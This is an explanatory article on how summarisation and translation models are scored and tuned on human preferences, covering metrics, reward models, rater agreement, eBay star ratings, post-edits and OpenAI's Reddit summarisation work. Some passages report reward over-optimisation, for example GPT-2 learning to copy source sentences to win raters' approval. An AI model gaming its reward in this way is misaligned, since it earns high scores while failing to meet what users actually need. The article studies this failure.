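# Tuning summarisation and translation models on human preferences: how quality is measured

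## How summaries and translations are scored, and how human judgements train a model

Language models now condense texts (automatic summarisation) and translate them into other languages (machine translation). A developer usually starts by training a model on examples that people wrote, such as articles with their summaries or sentences with their translations. A second stage, preference tuning, uses people's opinions of the model's own output. Raters, who may be crowdworkers, hired labellers, professional translators or customers, say which of two texts is better or how good a single text is. Further training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of text they favoured.

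The second stage addresses a weakness of imitation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that training on written examples does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. Raters do make that distinction, but the developer then needs a score to train on and a score that shows whether the training worked, and good scores are hard to obtain.

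### One source, many good outputs

Most sentences have a very large number of correct translations. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to count them. Their annotators took 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences, 24 words long on average, and typed in English equivalents for each phrase ("prime minister", "premier", "head of government"), which they then combined into equivalents for longer and longer phrases. A single annotator typically produced millions of English versions of one sentence, and the annotators' pooled work typically contained more than 20 billion. Even these sets often lacked translations that other people had written independently. Turning an independent translation into the nearest version in the set took about 19 edits per 100 words for Arabic and 34 for Chinese. About half of those edits were minor, such as adding or removing an optional "the" or replacing "that" with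 "this".

People who summarise the same documents choose different facts as well as different words. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) broke 100-word summaries of the same documents into separate facts. Four people's summaries contained 34 to 40 distinct facts between them, and ten people's contained about 60. A summary's score against one other person's summary, on a scale from 0 to 1, could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on whose summary was used for comparison.

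The cheapest way to score an output is to compare it with a reference, a summary or translation that a person wrote. But the same source text has many acceptable summaries or translations, so an output can differ from the reference without being worse.

### Four kinds of score

Overlap metrics count the words or characters that an output shares with a reference. The usual one for summaries is ROUGE, which was used in 79% of the recent summarisation papers surveyed in *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its simplest form, ROUGE-1 recall, is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the output. If the reference is "The council rejected the new tax", the output "The council approved the new tax" contains five of its six words and scores 5/6, even though it reverses the meaning. "Councillors voted down the levy" is a faithful paraphrase, but it shares only the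 word "the" with the reference and scores 1/6. Counting longer stretches does not help here. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words, gives the false summary 3/5 and the true one 0. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, and its recall is again 5/6 and 1/6.

For translation the classic overlap metric is BLEU. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), started from precision, the share of the output's words that occur in a reference. Plain precision is easy to fool: the output "the the the the the the the" would score 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat". They therefore capped the credit for each word at the number of times it occurs in any one reference, which brings the score down to 2/7. BLEU computes this capped precision for single words and for runs of two, three and four words (p₁ to p₄), and combines them:

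BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which stops a system from scoring well by producing only a few words that are likely to match the reference. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. An output 80% as long as its reference loses about 22% of its score.

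Because the formula multiplies the four precisions, a single zero makes the score zero. "The council approved the new tax" shares no run of four words with its reference, so its BLEU is 0, although its ROUGE-1 is 5/6. Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets, where they add up the counts over all sentences before dividing, and they warned that scores on individual sentences would often differ from human judgements. On a test set of about 500 sentences, BLEU ranked three commercial translation programs and two human translators in the same order as people did when they rated a sample of the translations from 1 to 5. The better of the two human translators scored only 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four.

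A third overlap metric, chrF, compares sequences of up to six characters in its standard settings. It therefore gives "councillors" partial credit as a match for "council", whereas the basic forms of ROUGE and BLEU give none.

Summaries written by people also score poorly on these metrics. When Casola and colleagues scored them against other people's summaries of the same texts, the average ROUGE-L was between 25 and 29 out of 100 in all three of their collections. They also ranked summarisation systems 100 times, drawing a different set of references each time. Except in a collection of extremely short summaries, the ROUGE and BLEU rankings with one reference per text often differed a good deal between draws, so a different reference could have changed which system came first.

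Learned metrics predict how a human would rate a text instead of counting matching words. Developers build them by taking a pretrained language model and training it further on texts with human ratings. As Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, COMET-22 turns the source, the translation and the reference into vectors and computes a score from them. Developers trained it largely on ratings that WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, gathered between 2017 and 2019. COMETKiwi, a related metric, works without the reference, which is known as quality estimation. BERTScore falls between the overlap metrics and the learned ones. It matches words by the similarity of their vectors, so "tax" and "levy" can count as close, but it is not trained on human ratings.

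An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare outputs. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026), for instance, the judge checks a translation against a list of criteria, marks each error with its type and severity, and then gives a score from 0 to 100.

All of these stand in for human ratings, which take several forms. Raters may compare two outputs and pick the better one, score an output on a short scale, or give it a number from 0 to 100. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. At WMT in 2025, most raters used a slider where 0 meant "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". WMT (2026) has raters mark the errors in a translation before they score it, with three systems' outputs on the screen at once. Comparisons don't require raters to share an idea of what a 5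 is, but the better of two texts may still be useless.

### From comparisons to a reward

Training a model takes far more judgements than people can supply. Developers therefore train a stand-in for the raters, the reward model, and use its scores in their place. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a summarisation model by adding a layer that outputs a single number, r, for a post and its summary. The training data are preference pairs, two outputs for the same source with a mark on the one that the rater chose. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

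loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a rater would choose the better text.

| Gap (r_better − r_worse) | Predicted preference for the better text | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Most of the learning comes from pairs that the model gets wrong, because a pair affects the model's weights in proportion to one minus the predicted preference. This factor is 0.73 for a pair in the wrong order by 1 point, 0.27 for a pair in the right order by 1 point, and close to zero for a pair in the right order by a wide margin.

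Disagreement among raters also affects the scores. If 73 out of 100 raters choose summary A over summary B, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, because any wider gap raises the loss on the 27 dissenting votes more than it lowers it on the other 73. A small gap may mean that raters see little difference between two summaries, or that they see a large difference but disagree about which is better, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which. A single score has no meaning by itself, since adding 10 to every r leaves the gaps unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the reference summaries averaged 0.

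The next step is to train the summarising or translating model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The policy does not train on r alone, however. The full reward is

R = r − β × log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y for source x, π_start(y|x) is the probability that the model gave it before this stage began, and β sets the weight of the second term. Suppose β is 0.05, and the policy makes each of a summary's 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) 1.5 times as probable as the starting model did. The logarithm of the ratio is 40 × 0.405, or 16.2, and the penalty is 0.81. If r is 2, R is 1.19. A plainer summary with an r of only 1.5, and the same probability as at the start, has no penalty,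 so its R is higher, at 1.5.

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into a single way of writing and keeps its outputs close to the kind of summary the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores for very different texts may be worthless. Without the penalty, the policy can reach over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while people like the texts less and less. A later method, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

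### How far raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their hired labellers closely, found that labellers and researchers chose the same summary 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree on half of the pairs, so these figures show less agreement than they may seem to.

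Chance-corrected measures take this into account. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance alone would give. With p_e at 50%, an agreement of 77% becomes a kappa of 0.54. The correction bites hardest when one answer is much more common than the other. Two raters who each call 90% of translations acceptable, without so much as looking at them, will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If a study then reports 85% agreement, kappa is a mere 0.17.

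Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and to incomplete data. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. Nenkova and Passonneau reached an alpha of 0.81 when they separately divided the same summaries into facts, and they cite 0.67 as the threshold for good reliability.

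Correlation instead measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line. Kendall's uses only their order. Without ties, it is the share of item pairs that have the same order in both sets minus the share that have opposite orders, so 80% and 20% give 0.6. If one rater scores every item 20 points lower than another, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never match.

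Both kinds of difference seem to be present in data from Tencent's Hunyuan team, who asked ten professional raters to score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Differences in strictness could explain some of that spread, but they can't change which of two translations a rater scores higher, and the raters matched the experts' verdict in only 54.7% of pairs on average. The experts reached their verdicts by revising and averaging the same raters' scores, which if anything should have raised that figure. When the team's LLM judge scored each translation ten times, the standard deviation was 3.3 points. The comparison with the human raters is limited, because ten runs of one judge are more like one person rating ten times than like ten people, and a judge can repeat the same mistake consistently.

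Low agreement among people also makes it hard to say how good an automatic rater is. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that on some tasks language models agreed with human raters as well as the raters agreed with each other, but that agreement was low throughout. The models may be as good as people at these tasks, or the ratings may be too noisy to show a difference.

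### Ranking systems and ranking single texts

Whether a metric agrees with raters depends on what it has to rank. System-level ranking compares the overall quality of systems, and segment-level ranking compares single outputs. A metric can rank systems well but single outputs badly. In the invented example below, systems A and B have translated the same four texts, and raters and a metric have scored every translation from 0 to 100.

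| Text | Raters, A | Raters, B | Metric, A | Metric, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| 2 | 70 | 55 | 58 | 61 |
| 3 | 90 | 75 | 66 | 70 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 74 | 43 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 65 | 60 |

The metric matches the raters in scoring A higher on average, but it ranks the two systems in the opposite order from the raters on every text. On texts 1 to 3, the raters score A higher and the metric scores B higher. On text 4, this is reversed.

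A metric that is unreliable on single texts can still rank systems reliably, mostly because random errors cancel when scores are averaged. Suppose system A's translations are always 3 points better than system B's, and the metric's error on each translation is random, with a standard deviation of 15 points. On a single text, the metric will score A higher about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Averaged over 400 texts, the error in the difference between the systems shrinks to about 1 point, and the metric will score A higher more than 99% of the time. Errors that are always in the same direction, such as a bonus for long outputs, do not cancel however many texts are used.

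WMT's results also differ between ranking systems and scoring single segments. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues found that LLM judges did best on systems, while chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, which like BERTScore compares word vectors with those of a reference, did best on segments. The organisers called this surprising and could not fully explain it. A year later, LLM judges led at both levels, according to the WMT results that Tencent's Hunyuan team reproduces. A judge running on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924 for systems and 0.736 for segments, compared with 0.890 and 0.601 for chrF. WMT had also changed its segment-level statistic and its test texts since 2025, so better judges may not be the only reason for the reversal.

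A metric that agrees with human judgements at the system level is good enough for choosing between finished systems. Training requires a metric that is also accurate on individual outputs, because the policy receives a reward for each output, and a developer who uses a metric to build preference pairs relies on it to rank two individual texts. BLEU was designed to compare systems over a whole test set, which doesn't require accurate scores for individual texts.

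Another difficulty, even for a metric that does well at both levels, is that researchers measure its agreement with raters mostly on outputs that were not produced to score highly on it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), an automatic ranking released before the human one, warns that it may favour systems that generate many candidate translations and use a metric to pick which one to submit. The organisers planned to replace it with the human ranking for that reason. Those systems use a metric only to select among outputs, whereas preference tuning on a metric changes the model itself, through many updates that all push towards a higher score.

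Any claim that preference tuning has improved a summarisation or translation model therefore depends on whether the raters agree with each other, whether the metric's scores match the raters' judgements at the level at which the developer uses the metric, and whether they still match after a model has trained on it.

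## Customer ratings of translations at eBay

The cheapest raters are people who already read machine translations, such as the customers of an international shopping site. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used customer ratings from eBay, which translated the titles of English product listings into Spanish. Earlier researchers had only simulated this kind of feedback.

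When a customer hovered the mouse over a translated title, the English original appeared with five stars and an invitation to rate the translation. eBay did not explain what one star or five stars meant. The log held about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. About a third of the titles had more than one rating, and the researchers averaged these. Of all the titles, 58% had a final rating of five stars.

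To find out whether the stars reflected quality, three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations on the same scale, with a written definition for each level. Their average ratings had almost no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). For example, customers gave one star to a title for three varieties of bush bean, while the experts gave it 4.66. The Spanish title had moved the word "King" from the name of one variety to the end of another, so the customers may have been right to rate it low.

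The experts' ratings are a weak standard for comparison because the experts hardly agreed with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.12. Three other annotators had the easier task of accepting or rejecting a customer's rating, and their kappa was 0.45. They accepted 42.3% of 2,000 ratings by majority vote, and tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that customers may have been rating the photo, the product or the whole purchase, and they could not rule out malicious ratings. Most titles are also strings of keywords, which are hard for anyone to judge.

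### Learning from a log

In the training loop described earlier, the policy writes new outputs and a reward model scores them. The eBay log contained only one translation per title, written by the production system, with its star ratings. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, because a gambler sees what one pull pays but not what another would have paid. Learning from a log suits companies because they can test the new model before any customer sees its output.

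The simpler of the two methods that Kreutzer and colleagues tried has four steps:

1. Rescale the average stars of each logged translation to a reward between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the probability that the new model gives to that translation, adjusted for its length.
3. Divide this probability by the sum of the probabilities for all the logged translations in the current batch, which gives the translation's share.
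4. Adjust the model's weights to raise the sum of reward × share over the batch.

The division in the third step matters because no reward is negative. Suppose a batch has three translations with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the model gives each a probability of 0.2. Without the division, the sum is 0.3, and the model could double it by doubling all three probabilities, including the worst translation's. With the division, each share is 1/3 and the sum is 0.5, which doubling all three probabilities would not change. Doubling only the best translation's probability changes the shares to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and raises the sum to 0.625. The model can therefore raise the sum only by shifting share from lower-rated translations to higher-rated ones.

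A low reward makes the logged translation less likely but doesn't indicate what to write instead. The second method tries to provide this information with a reward model, trained on the log to predict the stars for any title and translation. The new model writes five translations of each title, and the reward model scores them. For the logged translation, the method also uses the difference between the real and predicted stars, which corrects some of the reward model's errors.

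### Stars that worked no better than random numbers

The starting model was trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs, none of them product titles. The table gives BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a test set of 1,000 titles.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.38 |
| Logged stars | 28.19 |
| Logged stars, shuffled at random | 28.19 |
| Logged stars and reward model | 28.41 |
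| Imitating the five-star translations | 34.35 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |
| Imitating all logged translations | 34.47 |

Training on the customers' real star ratings gave the same result as training on shuffled ones. The reward model did not help either, since its predictions for titles outside its training data correlated at only 0.12 with the customers' ratings. It also scored translations with serious faults too highly. Training against it raised the predicted reward from 53.9 to about 55.4, while the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference translation rose from 58 to 64 per 100 words. This looks like a small case of over-optimisation, although the loss of quality was measured by an automatic score and not by human judges.

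The learning methods could work with a different reward. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the star ratings with BLEU scores against references, the simpler method gained 1.8 points and the one with a reward model gained 2.7. Shuffling the scores removed the gain. This was an easier test, because the reward and the final measure were both forms of BLEU, but it suggests that the problem was the star ratings.

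Training the new model to imitate logged translations with five-star ratings raised its score by six points. A random selection of logged translations worked about as well, so the ratings contributed almost nothing to the gain. The model was mostly learning to translate product titles the way eBay's production system did.

### Search queries as a signal

eBay also recorded what customers did. When a customer searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, searched the English listings and translated the titles it found into Spanish. If the customer clicked on a title, the log kept it together with the query. After removing cases where the query translation or the search had probably gone wrong, the researchers had 164,065 examples, 15% of the original collection.

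They assumed that people who want to buy something know the right word for it. One customer searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title in which "lock" was translated as "cerradura", which more often means a door lock. The title contained one of the two query words, so its query recall was 0.5.

In training, the model sampled its own translations and received a reward for each word that matched the query, with some allowance for spelling. This reward alone would have taught the model to write only the query words, so Kreutzer and colleagues also trained it to imitate the logged translations. Query recall rose from 46.0% to 68.1%, compared with 65.3% for the production system. BLEU reached 34.52, six points above the starting model.

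Nearly all of those six points came from imitation. A model that imitated the same translations without seeing the queries scored 34.39 BLEU and 63.2% query recall. The customers' behaviour therefore added 0.13 BLEU points and about five points of query recall, which the training rewarded. The training also had side effects. In a title for make-up brushes, the model picked up "brochas" (brushes) from the queries, but it translated "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation. The study reports no human ratings of the new titles.

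Feedback inferred from users' behaviour has also had mixed results with chatbots. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to learn from users' replies, such as requests for clarification. Using the content of these replies helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Simulated raters

A year before the eBay study, simulations had suggested that a translation model could cope with poor ratings. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, used the BLEU score of each sentence as its true rating and distorted it in three ways:

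- Coarseness: they rounded the score to a few levels, like stars.
- Noise: they added a random error, whose size they took from crowdworkers' ratings of 7,200 translations. A translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from a single rater.
- Skew: they raised the score, which lies between 0 and 1, to a power. A power of 4 imitates a very harsh rater, who turns a 0.3 into 0.008.

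With undistorted ratings, training raised average sentence BLEU by 2.8 points for German to English and 1.1 for Chinese to English. Noise as large as that in the crowdworkers' ratings cut these gains by about 30%. Rounding the ratings to six levels did no harm, and at least 90% of the gain remained under most degrees of skew.

Under all three distortions, the ratings still depend on translation quality, and the random errors largely cancel over many sentences. The eBay ratings seem not to have depended on quality, so averaging them would not have helped. The simulated raters also scored each new translation as the model wrote it, whereas the eBay models could learn only from the log.

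### Five-point ratings and pairwise choices

More careful raters or a different question might produce better feedback than customer ratings. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) compared rating translations individually with choosing between two. They took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations of similar length that differed considerably in their overlap with the reference. Sixteen university students, fluent in both languages, rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen others saw them in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". Raters saw a quarter of the material twice, to test whether they would give the same answer again.

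| | 5-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, adjusted for each rater's strictness | 0.28 | – |
| Agreement of raters with themselves (alpha) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of the reward model with edits to the reference (sign removed) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Gain in BLEU after training | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The adjustment for strictness subtracts a rater's average from each of their ratings and divides the result by their standard deviation. Agreement between raters was about equally low for 5-point ratings and pairwise choices, and far below the usual threshold of 0.67. Raters were more consistent with themselves when choosing between two translations, but there were so few raters that the difference could be due to chance. Agreement was higher for the 5-point scale after the least consistent raters were removed (0.51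 against 0.39), but higher for pairwise choices after the most disputed items were removed (0.35 against 0.32).

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used each model to adapt a general translation model to TED talks. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with choices. Learning from the logged ratings without a reward model gave 27.5. Training on references would have raised BLEU by up to 7 points. The reward models also learned from 90,000 other translations, scored by BLEU against references, so some of the gain may not come from the raters.

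The researchers took the results as a sign that more reliable feedback leads to better reward models and better translations, but one of their controls casts doubt on that explanation. When they replaced the human judgments with scores computed from BLEU, which contain no disagreement between raters, ratings still produced a larger gain than comparisons (1.2 points against 0.8), so unreliable raters can't be the cause of that gap. A choice between two translations probably contains less information than a position on a scale, which would matter most with only 400 pairs.

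Comparisons nevertheless became a standard form of training data, and OpenAI used them for summarisation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) objects that researchers had promoted comparisons for summarisation without evaluating how reliable they were. This is too harsh on Stiennon and colleagues, who did report how often their labellers agreed, but agreement on comparisons alone can't show whether ratings would have been worse. The 2018 experiment doesn't settle this either, because it covers only 30 students, one language pair and a small reward model. A developer who can collect many more pairs may not have the same disadvantage.

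A later experiment with professional translators also found little difference between simply choosing the better of two translations and judging translations one at a time. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three people judge each translation in every format and measured how much they agreed on which of two translations was better. The experiment deliberately used systems of similar quality.

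| Format | Alpha, Chinese to English | Alpha, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Marking errors, two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Seeing both translations helped most when the translators also had to mark the errors. Choosing between two translations without marking errors cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time.

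### Translators' corrections as preference pairs

Many companies have translators correct machine output before publishing it, which is called post-editing. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that each correction yields a preference pair without anyone comparing two texts, because the editor wrote the correction to improve on machine output that was not good enough. Companies often train on the correction as a reference and throw the original output away.

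A corrected translation and its original share most of their words, so training a model only on corrections can also make the originals more likely. This happened when Berger and colleagues trained a model to imitate 7,000 German corrections. Before this training, the model gave the correction a higher probability than the original in 58% of test pairs. Imitation raised this to 62%, and imitation followed by preference tuning raised it to 70%. The preference-tuned translations also scored higher on learned metrics, but the study reports no human ratings of them, and the researchers had used one of those metrics to decide when to stop training.

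The software company SAP uses corrections more narrowly, to teach a model which dictionary term to choose. Its dictionary gives 27 German translations for "transfer", and the right one depends on whether goods, data or a phone call are being transferred. In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) collected 123,518 cases in which an editor had replaced one dictionary term with another. As at eBay, most of the improvement came from imitation. Training the model to imitate the corrections raised the share of correct terms from 36.1% to 53.7%. Further training that combined preference tuning with extra weight on the terms raised it to 56.3%, without a significant change in COMET. Further imitation training with the same weighting but no preference pairs reached 55.8%, so the pairs may have added very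 little.

Corrections also go out of date. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, where the available corrections were made to the output of older systems. A newer model already translates better than the corrected text in most respects, though the corrections are still useful for a few things, such as following the company's style guide. On about 24,000 English–Hindi examples, ordinary direct preference optimisation brought no improvement. The method widens the gap in probability between the correction and the original, which can make an inferior correction more likely.

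StalePO instead pushes down the probability of both texts, and pushes harder on the uncorrected one. It also penalises any drop in the probability of the model's own earlier translation, and limits how far the model's predictions shift at each token. An LLM judge checked seven aspects of each translation, including accuracy, fluency and style. The share of segments that passed all seven checks rose by 14.9 percentage points, and professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a rise of 13.8. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points according to the judge's ratings and 3.5 according to the translators. For English–Turkish, the judge's ratings showed a smaller overall gain of 4.6 points, which no human evaluation has confirmed.

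Dhaipule and colleagues also scored the Hindi models in the traditional way, using the corrections as references. Training a model to imitate the corrections raised BLEU from 37.4 to 45.8, while StalePO lowered it to 36.4 and also came last on chrF and COMET. The references were biased towards the old system's wording. In the training data, 55% of the corrections were closer to the old system's output and only 24% were closer to the new model's. A developer who relied on BLEU would have chosen imitation, which raised the share of segments passing every check by only 1.8 points.

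## OpenAI's summarisation experiments, 2019 to 2021

eBay's customers may not have been judging the translations at all. Paid raters with written instructions should at least judge the right thing, and OpenAI used them in three summarisation projects between 2019 and 2021. In the first project, the raters rewarded summaries that the researchers thought poor. The second was largely an attempt to bring the raters' choices into line with the researchers' own. The third applied the method to whole books, which nobody can check quickly.

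### A model that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The reference summaries were the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries that people add to their own Reddit posts and the highlights that CNN and the Daily Mail publish with their articles.

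Raters working for Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read a text with four summaries and picked the best. The researchers had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model's output changed. With four options, the loss for the reward model is

loss = −log(e^(r_best) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄)))

where r_best is the score of the summary that the rater picked. The fraction is the predicted probability of that choice. It is 25% when all four summaries have the same score, and 48% when the chosen one is 1 point ahead of the other three.

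Throughout training, the system sent the policy's latest summaries to raters and retrained the reward model 19 times, so that the reward model could keep up with changes in the policy's writing. Three-quarters of the remaining labels were due by the halfway point, and training paused whenever the raters fell behind. About two times out of three, raters preferred the resulting model to one that had learned only from choices between GPT-2's original summaries.

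After collecting 60,000 labels for each kind of text, the researchers compared the model with several alternatives. They used 1,024 posts and 1,024 articles, with three raters voting on each.

| Which summary the majority preferred | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback model over the reference | 96% | 84% |
| Feedback model over a model that imitated references | 97% | 80% |
| Feedback model over the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
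| First three sentences over the reference | 97% | 89% |

The model beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the post, so it had probably not learned to summarise well. It had learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. It was selective about which sentences it copied. On Reddit, 28% of its summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did so when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "so". GPT-2 already skipped such openings before the training, so this selectiveness may not have come from the raters.

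### Why copying won

Under the instructions given to raters, a summary was bad if it included information that wasn't in the text. The instructions did not mention copying. Copied sentences were nearly always accurate, but a model of this size often made mistakes when it paraphrased, such as swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, and found that 26 of the feedback model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. A model that had imitated references before learning from feedback copied far less (6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news), but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. Raters preferred the feedback model to this one on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles.

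GPT-2 copied some sentences before the training began. According to Ziegler and colleagues, these copies were accurate, so the training reinforced them and the policy copied more and more.

Accuracy cannot fully explain the raters' choices, because they also preferred the first three sentences to human-written references. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters worked fast by mainly checking whether a summary was copied, which is easy to see. Such habits were hard to catch in the live set-up because Scale had to return answers quickly and could sometimes identify a poor rater only after the reward model had trained on that person's choices. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes the copying to what the raters were told, saying the researchers had "only asked them to ensure accuracy". This slightly understates the instructions, which also asked for a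 useful summary that states the important points.

Agreement figures pointed to the same problem. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, and two raters did so 46% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%. The paper gives two different figures for agreement between a researcher and a rater, 38% and 46%. The policy was learning preferences that the researchers only partly shared. They warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it, because a good result shows only that the model pleases those raters.

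### Training the raters

Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, changed the texts, the timing and the treatment of the raters. They trained only on Reddit posts, because a summary that copies the opening sentences of a news article is too hard to beat. From about 3 million posts, they removed duplicates, certain sensitive topics and forums that a general reader would not understand. They also kept only posts where the poster's own summary was 24 to 48 tokens long, which limited the effect of length on the comparisons. This left 123,169 posts, about two-thirds of which concerned relationships. Reinforcement learning needs no reference summaries, so they could use a larger set of 287,790 posts for it.

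The training repeated three steps:

1. Collect summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy, the model that had only imitated references and the post's author. Show them to raters in pairs.
2. Train a reward model on all the comparisons so far.
3. Train the policy against this reward model, with the KL penalty described earlier.

The reward model no longer changed while the policy was training. Raters labelled large batches between training runs, which gave the researchers time to check the labels. The first reward model was trained on 10,790 comparisons, and the final dataset contained 64,832. Going by the paper's breakdown, less than a quarter of these included a summary from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning.

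The researchers also supervised the raters much more closely. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that there were about 80 raters. They earned an hourly wage, so they had less reason to hurry. During paid training, raters sometimes learned right after a comparison which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the worst performers. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and discussed disagreements in video calls.

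For each comparison, raters first wrote down what they understood from the two summaries alone, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had just read the post would overlook. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

The instructions listed six qualities, with more weight on those near the top: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. The order matters when no summary has all six. In one post, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, and that her bridal party was hard to organise. Summary A mentioned both worries but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all. Summary B was accurate but left out most of the post, saying only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law.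 Four raters chose A and three chose B.

### Reddit results

Raters preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate reference summaries, and about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model.

The feedback models also got higher ratings than the imitation models for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The difference was largest for coverage. All the models scored high on coherence. The larger feedback model got the top score of 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the imitation model of the same size and 23% for the references.

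Copying does not explain this model's success. About 46% of the adjacent word pairs in its summaries also appeared in the post, slightly less than for the imitation model (49%) and much less than for the same model before any summarisation training (61%). Raters' preferences also seem to have changed. In 2019 they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the reference 97% of the time, whereas Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying did poorly on Reddit. Better raters may explain only part of this change, because the researchers had also removed many of the weaker references.

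The references were still a low standard for comparison. Reddit users write them quickly for their own posts, and OpenAI acknowledges that they are not of the highest possible quality, so a model that beats them does not necessarily summarise as well as a skilled human writer.

### News articles

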